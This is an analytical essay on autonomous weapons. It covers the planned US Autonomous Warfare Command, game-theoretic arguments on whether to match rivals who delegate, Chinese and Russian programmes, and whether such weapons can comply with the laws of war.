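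The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is ambiguous in the same way. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and it would have some of the powers of a military service (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working capability. Congress has to authorise a new combatant command, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act (Vincent, 2026).

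Despite its name, the command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and keep adapting them. An unmanned aircraft may have a pilot watching its video feed for the whole flight. Hegseth's lesson from Ukraine was also about adapting quickly, which an army can do while people choose every target.

### Three games

Even if rivals delegate, whether a state should follow them depends on how it values the possible outcomes. Suppose two states each choose to delegate or show restraint without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one state's payoff in each outcome, with higher numbers better. The same table applies to the other state.

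| Game | Both restrain | Delegate alone | Restrain alone | Both delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation pays | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Mutual restraint is best | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Unreliable weapons | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When delegation brings an advantage, a state does better by delegating, whether or not its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival delegates. Both therefore delegate and get 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back. People who argue that "they will do it anyway" assume this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

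In the game where mutual restraint is best, a state prefers it to an advantage over its rival, perhaps because the advantage would make every crisis more dangerous. Its choice now depends on what it expects the rival to do. If the rival shows restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and delegation is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. The two are equal when p is one half, and restraint is better when p is higher.

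That threshold depends on the size of the payoffs. Suppose a government that restrains itself alone would lose a war, and it values that outcome at −7 instead of 1. Restraint is then worth 11p − 7, so the rival must be at least 90% likely to restrain itself for restraint to be the better choice. Two governments that both want restraint can end up delegating because neither is confident enough that the other will restrain itself.

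If autonomous weapons are unreliable, a state that delegates decisions to them harms itself, for instance through friendly fire or attacks that nobody ordered. Restraint gives the state a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival also shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival delegates, so restraint is always better. The state may still suffer from its rival's weapons, but copying them would make things worse.

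Something similar happened with biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the Soviets went on to build an enormous secret programme, as a sceptic of restraint would have predicted. Yet few people now think the United States should have kept its germ weapons, which were hard to control and added little to a nuclear arsenal.

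Two states that face the choice repeatedly can both keep restraining, even when each would gain from delegating in a single round. Suppose each sees what the other did and restrains until the other delegates, then delegates for good. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 every time. If the chance of a further round is d, the state gains nothing by cheating as long as d is at least one half. But if the victim takes five rounds to notice, d⁵ has to be at least one half, so d must be at least about 87%. Software is easy to hide, so slow discovery is the more realistic assumption.

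The payoffs from delegating a decision to AI may also depend on the task. Delegation probably helps when a ship has seconds to stop a missile. For a nuclear launch, where one false alarm could destroy the country that built the system, the payoffs look much more like those for unreliable weapons. Someone who says that "we" must match "them" should therefore say which decision they mean.

### What China wants from AI

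China's army is investing in military AI, but the evidence that it intends to remove people from decisions to fire is thin. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Most of the targeting requests were for ways to find, identify and track targets, such as using sonar to recognise submarines. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

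Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The researchers saw no classified documents, found no requests for major weapons, and largely left out robotics and autonomous vehicles. Their study is therefore good evidence about the steps before firing a weapon but weak evidence about the firing itself.

*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by the same researchers, reports that the PLA is developing drone swarms that can identify and track an adversary and coordinate attacks. Chinese state television showed one such system, Atlas, in March 2026. In September, the state electronics company CETC claimed that China was moving from small demonstrations of swarms to large-scale use, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times.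 CETC also conceded that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. None of this establishes whether an operator would approve the targets.

Under official Chinese doctrine, commanders make the decisions. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA's official newspaper. In 2018, 45 articles explicitly gave a human commander the final decision on operations that use AI, and in 2025, 153 did. Coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the rate rose only from about five such statements per 100 AI articles to about six. Lim counted phrases by keyword and acknowledges that officers' private beliefs can't be learned from an official newspaper. Still, a military preparing its officers to hand decisions to machines would have little reason to keep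 printing that commanders must make them.

But Lim also describes a pressure to rely more on AI. In January 2026 the Chinese government put two of its most experienced generals under investigation. Only one of the six men President Xi Jinping appointed to the top military commission in 2022 remains, and he has never commanded troops in the field. A leader who doesn't trust his officers may hope that software can make up for them. The CSET researchers similarly warn that the PLA may be tempted to substitute decision-support systems for weak and inexperienced officers.

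That would be dangerous, because a Chinese commander might misread a crisis by relying on a computer's advice. But it is a poor reason for the United States to copy China, since a force with experienced officers has less to gain from replacing their judgment.

Chinese writers disagree among themselves. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reported in November that some writers in the PLA's newspaper had argued that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command, and had pointed to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system. American analysts doubted that the Communist Party would let officers decide for themselves. A slow chain of command doesn't have to lead to autonomous weapons, since an army can also save time by letting a captain give approvals that used to require a general.

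CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found many other Chinese experts who openly worried that AI they couldn't trust would start or widen wars, kill civilians or attack their own side. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, adds practical obstacles, including dependence on foreign chips and uncertainty about whether the PLA has enough skilled staff. These doubts suggest that some Chinese experts consider autonomy risky because the weapons are unreliable, though they don't prove that China will hold back.

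### Russia, and whether restraint would matter

Russia has gone further in combat, with the V2U and the drone that apparently had no operator when it attacked the Zaporizhzhia petrol station. Earlier Russian projects often fell short of their publicity. When Russia tested the Uran-9, a remotely controlled armoured vehicle, in Syria in 2018, operators lost contact with it 17 times for about a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, according to Russian military researchers. In early 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of Russia's space agency, promised that a robot called Marker would recognise and destroy Western tanks in Ukraine by itself, but no evidence has emerged that it did.

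Cheap drones have been more successful than those vehicles, and Russian engineers have an obvious reason to make the drones autonomous, because Ukraine jams their radio links. American restraint would hardly change that. So the claim that rivals will delegate decisions to AI regardless of what others do is fairly convincing in Russia's case.

The argument is less convincing for China, which is not fighting a war and watches the United States closely. An older CSET study found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI and feared that it would leave China less time to respond to an attack. Bresnick said on a podcast for Lawfare, an American website on law and security, "We worry that China is catching up to us." He added that the Chinese worry that they are still behind and that the gap may be growing.

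If that is right, American announcements probably influence Chinese programmes, and a headquarters called Autonomous Warfare Command may look like proof that Washington has decided to delegate, whatever its mission statement contains. But even if China speeds up in response to America, it won't necessarily slow down when America does. Bresnick also said that the Chinese hope to use AI to leapfrog the United States, and they could treat American restraint as an opening. China has said at UN talks that it favours a ban, though its definition is so narrow that the ban would cover few weapons.

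### How much comes from removing the person

People who claim that autonomy gives a decisive advantage often cite benefits that come from AI in general. Suppose a force needs 60 minutes to strike a vehicle: 40 to find and identify it, 15 to choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and five for a commander to decide. If software cuts the first 55 minutes to five, it saves 50 minutes. Removing the commander as well saves another five.

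The pressure on the commander also keeps growing because the five-minute decision, which used to take up a twelfth of the process, now takes up half. As software speeds up the other steps, the human decision becomes the most obvious delay left, even if it takes no longer than before. Chinese strategists have written of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human thought.

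Five minutes may matter if the target is a missile launcher, which could move in that time, but not if it is a fuel depot. In the real cases, AI has helped without removing the person from the decision. Terminal guidance helps Ukrainian drones hit targets that pilots have chosen, and Maven let a small team do the work of a much larger one while people still approved the strikes. But the school at Minab is a reminder that human approval can be a poor safeguard.

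Human review is harder with large swarms. If 80 drones each find a target within ten minutes, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each target, the checks take 40 minutes of work. Four people could finish in time, which is not many for an attack of that size. But they would need working video links to all 80 drones, and an enemy will try to jam those links. Removing the person therefore helps most when links fail or many targets appear within seconds, and fairly little otherwise.

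### The case for matching

Deterrence is the best general argument for delegation. An enemy that expects to win before its opponent's officers can react may be more willing to attack, and a country that could respond just as quickly would give that enemy less reason to try. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on autonomous weapons and deterrence, Horowitz argued that states may delegate because they fear losing quickly to faster machines and can't be sure how fast the other side's machines are.

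Like speed, dispersed forces, spare headquarters and large stocks of ammunition can deter an attacker, who has to consider whether the defender will still be able to fight a week later. These measures are expensive, which is one reason faster software appeals to governments.

The argument is more persuasive when drones attack in large numbers. At 150 km/h, 100 drones would cross the last 5 km to a base in two minutes. An operator who takes five seconds to approve each shot can approve 24 in that time, so the base needs at least five operators who make no mistakes and never choose the same target. An officer could instead approve firing on the whole group at once and let the guns pick the order, which makes sense when everything in that area of sky is hostile.

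The defender in this example needs autonomous defences, but it doesn't need its own swarms that hunt people, because those wouldn't stop the 100 drones. Such swarms might deter the enemy from sending the drones, or destroy the launchers, but so might ordinary missiles whose targets people have approved. People who argue "they have it, so we need it" often don't ask what would counter the enemy's weapon.

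Ukraine has the strongest claim of any country to let AI systems make military decisions. Russia invaded it, has more soldiers and already uses drones that may choose their own targets. Ukrainians can't reasonably expect Russia to stop because they set an example. In the terms of the games, Ukraine could lose its independence if it were the only side to show restraint.

Ukraine would want more autonomous drones even if Russia had none, because it lacks soldiers and loses radio links to its drones. It also has an unusual reason to be cautious, because it fights largely on its own territory, where a drone that mistakes a civilian car for a military one will probably kill Ukrainians. Ukraine's argument doesn't automatically apply to a wealthy country at peace, which has time to test its weapons and is less likely to lose everything if it waits.

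### The case against matching

Critics of matching usually start from the security dilemma, in which one state arms itself for protection, its rival feels less safe and arms too, and both end up in more danger. The dilemma is especially severe for autonomous weapons because, as with Anduril's Altius drones, an outsider can count them but may not be able to tell whether they will wait for approval. Horowitz also makes this point, and his article supports both sides because the uncertainty that gives a state reason to match its rival also leads the rival to assume the worst.

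Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, made a fuller case against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). In a crisis, they worry most about two swarms operating close together. Each side knows that the other could destroy its swarm within seconds, so each has a reason to attack first, which adds to the risk of a flash war. A country that matched its rival drone for drone would remove the rival's advantage but create a new reason for both to shoot early.

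Their argument is weaker for forces that are far apart, or that can tolerate losing some drones. Cheap drones might even calm a confrontation, because a government can lose ten of them without feeling that it has to retaliate. Which effect is stronger depends on what the drones are guarding and how much damage a first strike could do.

Altmann and Sauer also expect autonomous weapons to spread. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, whereas a drone that recognises targets needs a camera, a small computer and software that can be copied. Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, said in 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were already selling drones they advertised as fully autonomous, including for lethal strikes. The CSET researchers think advantages in this competition may be "hard won but ultimately short-lived".

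This should worry rich countries most. The United States has well-trained crews and good communications, which weaker enemies lack, and cheap autonomous weapons would let those enemies manage without either. If the United States leads the way in developing these weapons, it could therefore reduce its own advantage. Supporters of matching adversaries can answer that the technology will spread anyway, since most of it comes from civilian industry. That is largely true of the parts, but armed forces also supply combat data, tested designs and an example to follow, and they have some choice about how quickly they supply them.

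Forecasts of a race can also help bring it about. Paul Scharre, who worked on the original Directive at the Pentagon, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not fit the usual definition of an arms race, because spending on it was too small a share of defence budgets. Spending has grown a great deal since. Scharre also warned that governments that believe they are in a race may cut back on testing and deploy systems they don't fully understand. That warning has held up better, since Hegseth's instruction to accept "imperfect alignment" is close to what Scharre feared.

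A government may do better by delegating decisions to a well-tested weapon, but if it cuts back on testing to field the same weapon sooner, the weapon may be so unreliable that restraint would have been the better choice. The CSET researchers favour moving faster, but they also want more training for operators and more work on reliability before commanders trust these systems, which would make that speed much easier to defend.

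### An enemy's violations and the duty to civilians

Some people who say that adversaries will use autonomous weapons anyway also mean that an enemy who ignores the rules frees everyone else from them. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed conflicts are fought, does not allow this. Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, violations by one side do not release the other from its legal obligations towards civilians, including precautions such as checking that a target is military.

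A United Nations tribunal applied the same principle in the Kupreškić case. In April 1993 Bosnian Croat forces attacked the village of Ahmići, in central Bosnia, and killed more than 100 Muslim civilians. Some of the defendants tried to show that Muslim forces had committed similar crimes against Croats. In January 2000 the judges held that this was no defence, because a state owes these duties to the people they protect, whatever the enemy does. An appeal court later acquitted three of the men for lack of sufficient evidence, but it did not reinstate the defence.

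Reprisals are a partial exception. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians. The Kupreškić judges thought that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, also forbids them, but that part of the judgment is disputed. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, and Britain joined with a statement reserving a right to respond in kind to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians.

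Even on the more permissive view, a reprisal must be a proportionate last resort that stops when the enemy obeys the law again. A standing policy of using unlawful weapons because a rival has them could not meet those conditions. The rival also may not have broken the law, since no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons.

If a weapon cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough to be used lawfully, the enemy's use of a similar weapon does not make it lawful. If it can be used lawfully, its owner needs no excuse, and the enemy's conduct becomes an ordinary military reason to buy it, as it would be for a tank. The rule on violations does not determine whether a given system can be used lawfully.

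An enemy's conduct can still affect what the law requires in a particular attack. Forces must take "feasible" precautions, and fewer may be feasible when a missile is seconds away than when a target will still be there tomorrow. A commander under fire may therefore take fewer precautions, but this depends on the circumstances of the attack, not on whether the enemy has obeyed the law.

States could also make a future ban on autonomous weapons conditional. When they banned the use of poison gas in 1925, many reserved the right to use it against an enemy who used it first, so the treaty became a promise not to use gas first. A similar reservation would let a state use autonomous weapons against an enemy that had already used them, but the state would still have to distinguish civilians from soldiers.

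## Can an autonomous weapon comply with the laws of war?

International humanitarian law (IHL) requires the people who plan an attack to judge whether the target is lawful (distinction), whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive (proportionality), and what they can do to avoid mistakes and spare civilians (precautions). None of these rules mentions autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each shot. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can make these judgments properly before launching a weapon that will find its own targets later.

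Additional Protocol I sets out distinction in Article 48, proportionality in Article 51 and precautions in Article 57. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia, China, Ukraine and Britain. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but customary law binds them to much the same rules. Michael Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, treats the core of all three articles as customary in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He is a prominent defender of the view that existing law is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in detail for stricter limits in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), but agrees that the core rules are customary. The argument is therefore mostly about what the rules require, not which countries must obey them.

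### Distinction

An attacker may target enemy combatants and military objectives, but may target civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker may not target combatants who have surrendered or are too wounded or sick to fight. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time.

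An autonomous weapon compares its sensor readings with a target profile, such as the shape of a tank or the signal of a radar. This works best for objects that are military by nature. An enemy submarine differs from a merchant ship in sound and shape. But a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed is a target only while they use it, and it looks the same as the trucks in which civilians may be fleeing. The ICRC gives both examples and concludes that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature.

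People are harder to classify than objects, because a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. States have no agreed signal for surrender. Some treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave an arm in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help.

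Civilians who carry weapons are another problem, because a camera could detect the weapons but not the motive, which can determine whether the civilian is a lawful target. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to keep them remains protected from attack, but one who is taking them to the other side is a lawful target while doing so.

In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an unarmed American drone by waving white cloth. The drone was finding targets for a battleship's guns, and the operators watching its video understood the gesture. If nobody were watching, an autonomous weapon's software would have to recognise the gesture, and its designers may not have foreseen it.

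Schmitt replies that people often attack without seeing such details. Pilots routinely fire missiles at aircraft beyond visual range, and nobody seriously argues that those missiles are unlawful. People also misidentify targets they can see up close. In 1994 American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people.

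Artillery is lawful even though a shell cannot recognise a surrender. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people whom the attacker recognises, or "in the circumstances, should" recognise, as out of the fight. A gun crew whose shell lands after 30 seconds has little chance of learning that someone has just surrendered. A commander has much less excuse for sending a weapon to hunt people for hours, knowing that some of them will probably surrender in that time and that the weapon cannot recognise when they do.

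The ICRC adds that using such weapons in large numbers could violate the ban on "denying quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also warned in an August working paper (ICRC, 2026) that police forces might adopt such weapons. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows force only as a last resort, a condition that would be even harder for a machine to judge.

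### How accuracy depends on the area

Suppose 2% of the vehicles in an area are military, and a weapon's software correctly classifies 95% of military vehicles and 95% of civilian ones. Of every 1,000 vehicles, 20 are military and 980 are civilian. The software flags 19 of the military vehicles as military, but it also flags 49 of the civilian ones (5% of 980). Only 19 of the 68 flagged vehicles, or 28%, are military.

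In general, if p is the share of vehicles that are military and a is the software's accuracy on both kinds:

share of flagged vehicles that are military = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

The table applies the same 95% accuracy to areas with different traffic.

| Military share of vehicles | Military vehicles flagged per 1,000 | Civilian vehicles flagged per 1,000 | Share of flagged vehicles that are military |
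|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 90% | 855 | 5 | 99% |

A commander who moves the weapon from a busy highway to a road that the enemy has closed to civilians might go from the first row to the last without changing the software. Better software would also help, but for 95% of its flags to be correct in the first area, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 980, instead of one in 20.

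A second sensor can help too. If it is also 95% accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, 88% of the vehicles that both sensors flag in the first area will be military. But if a covered lorry looks like a troop carrier to both sensors, the second one adds little.

The share of vehicles that are military may also change during the search. Suppose half are military when the weapon arrives, and the enemy then withdraws nine in ten of its vehicles while civilian traffic continues. Now 9% of the vehicles are military, and about a third of new flags will be wrong.

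IHL sets no minimum percentage. An attack that would hit civilians 72% of the time is plainly unlawful, but lawyers could disagree about an attack that would hit them 5% of the time. According to the ICRC, a commander makes an indiscriminate attack by activating a weapon against military vehicles where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. On that reading, activating the weapon might be unlawful even in the area with 90% military traffic. Schmitt would ask whether that much doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, given the value of the target and the danger to friendly forces. He accepts more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet area.

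The ICRC's standard seems stricter than the one soldiers meet, since any army fighting among civilians can expect some mistakes. But Schmitt's standard is hard to program, as he admits, because people have to choose how much doubt will make the weapon hold fire, and the right amount changes with the situation.

### Proportionality

A commander may lawfully launch an attack that will probably kill civilians, as long as the expected harm isn't excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect. In Schmitt's example, an attack expected to kill five civilians does not become disproportionate if it kills 15.

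An autonomous weapon could estimate part of the harm with formulas like those armed forces already use. These combine a weapon's precision and blast with the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. But the weapon would miss a family sheltering in a basement unless it had information about them. The ICRC says that attackers must also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity.

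Military advantage is harder to calculate because it depends on the rest of the war. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying the same tank far from the front. Schmitt conceded in 2013 that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage robustly in the near future, and Human Rights Watch (2016) used that concession against him. AI has improved a lot since then, but a better model still needs information about what the commanders are trying to achieve and how the battle is going.

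Schmitt proposes that people set a limit in advance. A commander decides how much civilian harm would be acceptable for destroying a tank and programs the weapon with a very conservative figure. The weapon could then raise the limit for a concentration of tanks, or lower it for a tank heading away from the front.

Suppose an autonomous weapon may attack a tank only if the expected civilian deaths are no more than two. At noon the tank is shelling friendly troops, and two deaths might be proportionate. By three o'clock its brigade is negotiating a surrender, so destroying the tank would gain almost nothing and even one death would probably be excessive. No sensor on the weapon can detect the negotiations. Someone could transmit a new limit or recall the weapon, but only if the radio link works, and armies want autonomy partly so that weapons can operate without one. If the link fails, the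 limit already set has to be low enough for the moment in the mission when destroying the tank would gain the least, which may mean a limit of zero.

A weapon that makes 30 strikes, each with one expected civilian death, may stay within its limit for each strike and still kill 30 civilians. The ICRC would allow a commander to judge strikes as part of the whole attack when they serve a single purpose, such as destroying an air-defence network. Otherwise, the military advantage of each strike has to justify the civilian harm expected from it. In both cases the commander needs to know how many strikes the weapon might make, which is a good reason to cap the number.

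### Precautions

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. If they learn that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive, they must call off or pause the attack whenever feasible.

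To support these duties, an autonomous weapon needs current information and a way to stop. But it may lack important information that people elsewhere have. If an analyst learns that a column of trucks is carrying refugees, that helps only if someone can communicate with the weapon. The ICRC therefore argues that neither instructions issued before an attack nor a technical feature such as automatic deactivation is enough by itself. It wants weapons that let an operator watch and intervene, or that at least destroy or disable themselves when their task is over.

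Schmitt says the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if a weapon under human control would cause less civilian harm, achieve the same objective and pose no significant risk to its operator. He would also require the attacker to send a reconnaissance drone first if the military could spare one and it would measurably improve identification. The ICRC similarly says that a weapon's speed is no excuse for skipping a precaution that another weapon would have allowed.

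This agreement matters in a war like Ukraine's. When a pilot can pick a target by video and let terminal guidance steer the drone into it, an army would struggle to justify using a drone that picks its own targets and makes more mistakes. The rule may also require an army to use an autonomous weapon when it has a more accurate one available.

Schmitt acknowledges, however, that "feasible" can be interpreted broadly. A commander with too few pilots could say that human control was not practicable that day. That may be true in an emergency, but it is less convincing from a government that had years to train more pilots and bought autonomous drones instead.

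### Legal reviews before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of the Protocol requires member states to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Schmitt believes customary law requires all other states to review a new weapon before using it, though Human Rights Watch has suggested this is disputed. American policy on autonomous weapons calls for two legal reviews, one before formal development and one before the weapon enters service.

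Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They reject a weapon if nobody could aim it at a specific military target or control its effects. Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles were lawful by this test in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq could have fired them at troops in the open desert. Firing them at cities was still unlawful. By the same reasoning, Schmitt says, a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers may pass if it is meant for use in an empty desert and something keeps it there, such as a short range or a programmed boundary. A weapon for attacking people in cities would need to distinguish civilians from soldiers.

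Reviewers generally leave proportionality and precautions to the commander, because both depend on the particular attack. A weapon can therefore pass review and still be unlawful to use in most places where an army might want it.

Software makes this review harder because it changes. The ICRC says a state must repeat the review whenever a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets. It considers a weapon that keeps learning after launch likely to be indiscriminate by nature, because the user can't predict what it will attack. A manufacturer can avoid that problem by freezing the software before launch, but it will still want to send updates, and each update may change the software's output for any image.

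Testing an autonomous weapon's software could take a lot of work. Suppose reviewers want to be 95% confident that it mistakes no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. Even if the software makes no mistakes in the tests, they need about 3,000 independent trials, because software with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They may need another 3,000 each for snow, dust and darkness. If the software is updated monthly and retested each time, that is 36,000 trials a year for each condition.

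Computers can easily run thousands of recorded images, so the number alone isn't prohibitive. The greater difficulty is that recorded images don't include disguises the enemy hasn't used yet. A sensible compromise might be to repeat a standard set of tests after every update and hold a full review when the results change or the weapon gets a new task. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of their release makes even that harder to carry out.

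The ICRC also wants reviewers to be able to understand, predict and explain what a weapon will do. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches a result, but engineers can measure how often it is right. Armies already accept some chance of missing with artillery, whose shells scatter around the aiming point in a known pattern. But a shell that misses usually lands near the target, whereas a drone that misclassifies a vehicle may hit a school bus several kilometres from any enemy. Measured accuracy is therefore weaker evidence for an autonomous weapon than for artillery, unless the tests closely match the place where the weapon will search.

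### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Soldiers also break the law, and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually obey it better, though not perfectly. He points out that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It can have better sensors than a person and combine more information before firing. It need not feel fear or anger, or distort evidence to fit an expectation, as the crew of the Vincennes did. It could also report unlawful acts by the soldiers around it.

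Arkin's proposed safeguard is an "ethical governor", which Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. This program checks every attack that the robot's other software proposes against a list of constraints. If an attack would break one, the governor blocks it, notifies the planning software so that it can look for an alternative, and tells the operator which constraint the attack would have broken.

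The governor can only use the information it receives, so if the sensors label a bus as a troop carrier, the attack may pass every check. Arkin lists better recognition of combatants and civilians among the "daunting problems remaining", along with putting the law into a form that machines can use. He told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers get "little or no feedback" from the Pentagon after handing in such work, and he did not know whether the Pentagon would use his design.

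His main evidence about soldiers comes from a US Army mental-health survey in Iraq, which 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines answered anonymously between August and October 2006.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
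| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by unnecessarily damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to do so as those with low levels, which supports Arkin's point about emotion.

The results are disturbing, but they don't establish how often soldiers kill unlawfully. The figures Arkin quotes mostly concern attitudes, and the admitted misconduct was less serious than killing. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* understated the problem by saying that troops with such thoughts "did not act on them", since about one in ten admitted mistreating people or their property. The survey also didn't cover robots, so Arkin is comparing the measured failings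 of soldiers with the performance he hopes for from machines. Better training is another remedy, and Harben (2007) reported in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that the Army asked about ethics in order to improve it.

Removing emotion also has a drawback. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that compassion restrains soldiers, and that a dictator could use robots without fearing that they would refuse to fire on civilians. Schmitt answered that unchecked emotions had contributed to atrocities in Rwanda and the Balkans. Both arguments are right, but they apply to different crimes. A machine won't kill to avenge a dead friend, but a commander who wants a massacre can remove the governor's constraints and program machines to carry it out, without relying on soldiers who might refuse.

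Arkin's proposal is narrower than his general argument. In a later article, he recommended limiting autonomous weapons to intense wars between states and to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the demilitarised zone in Korea. The Korean zone makes sense because civilians are largely absent. Clearing rooms is a strange choice, since civilians often hide indoors and cornered fighters may surrender there.

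The United States made a broader case in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks. The paper describes weapons that destroy themselves if they miss, software that finds civilians in video, better estimates of damage, more accurate targeting, and robots that reduce the need to fire in self-defence. It cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

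Most of these benefits do not require a weapon to choose its own target. People aimed the laser-guided bombs, and an analyst can use software to find civilians without giving it control of a missile. The paper's closest examples to autonomous weapons are a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, and a bomb whose submunitions look for armoured vehicles. Both are for use against military objects, which are much easier to recognise than enemy fighters.

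Arkin's best argument is about self-preservation, but it has the same limitation. At a checkpoint, a robot can let a suspicious car come close because no soldier will die if the car explodes. A remotely controlled robot offers the same advantage while a person decides whether to fire. Autonomy adds something only when the link to the operator fails, and the robot could then hold fire because it has no life to protect.

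The research organisation CNA (2018) recommends that states concentrate on preventing mistaken engagements rather than on human control. Counting mistaken engagements is a reasonable way to compare the accuracy of soldiers and machines, provided the tests put both in the same situations and include people who are wounded or trying to surrender. The tests would also have to account for shared errors, because a software flaw, unlike one soldier's bad judgment, affects more than one patrol. It affects every weapon that runs the software until someone notices and issues a correction.

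### Can a commander judge every strike in advance?

Schmitt's main reply to Human Rights Watch is that a machine does not have to understand the law, because the person who deploys it makes the legal judgment. A commander who sends a weapon that can't recognise civilians into a town full of them attacks unlawfully and may be criminally responsible. The same weapon can be used lawfully against a tank formation in a remote desert. Schmitt thought *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 Human Rights Watch report he was answering, confused unlawful weapons with the unlawful use of lawful ones. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise argues that critics misunderstand distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

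The ICRC agrees that people must make the judgment. But it treats each attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, so the commander must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon remains active. The commander must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Whether Schmitt's reply works therefore depends on how far and how long the weapon may search.

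A simple formula shows how much difference this makes:

expected mistakes = civilian vehicles per km² per hour × area × hours × error rate

Suppose one new civilian vehicle appears per hour in every 10 square kilometres of an area, and a weapon mistakes 5% of them for military vehicles. If the weapon searches four square kilometres for half an hour, it meets 0.2 civilian vehicles on average and makes one mistake in every 100 missions. If it searches 100 square kilometres for nine hours, it meets 90 civilian vehicles on average and makes 4.5 mistakes per mission. The same weapon makes 450 times as many mistakes because the commander gave it more space and time.

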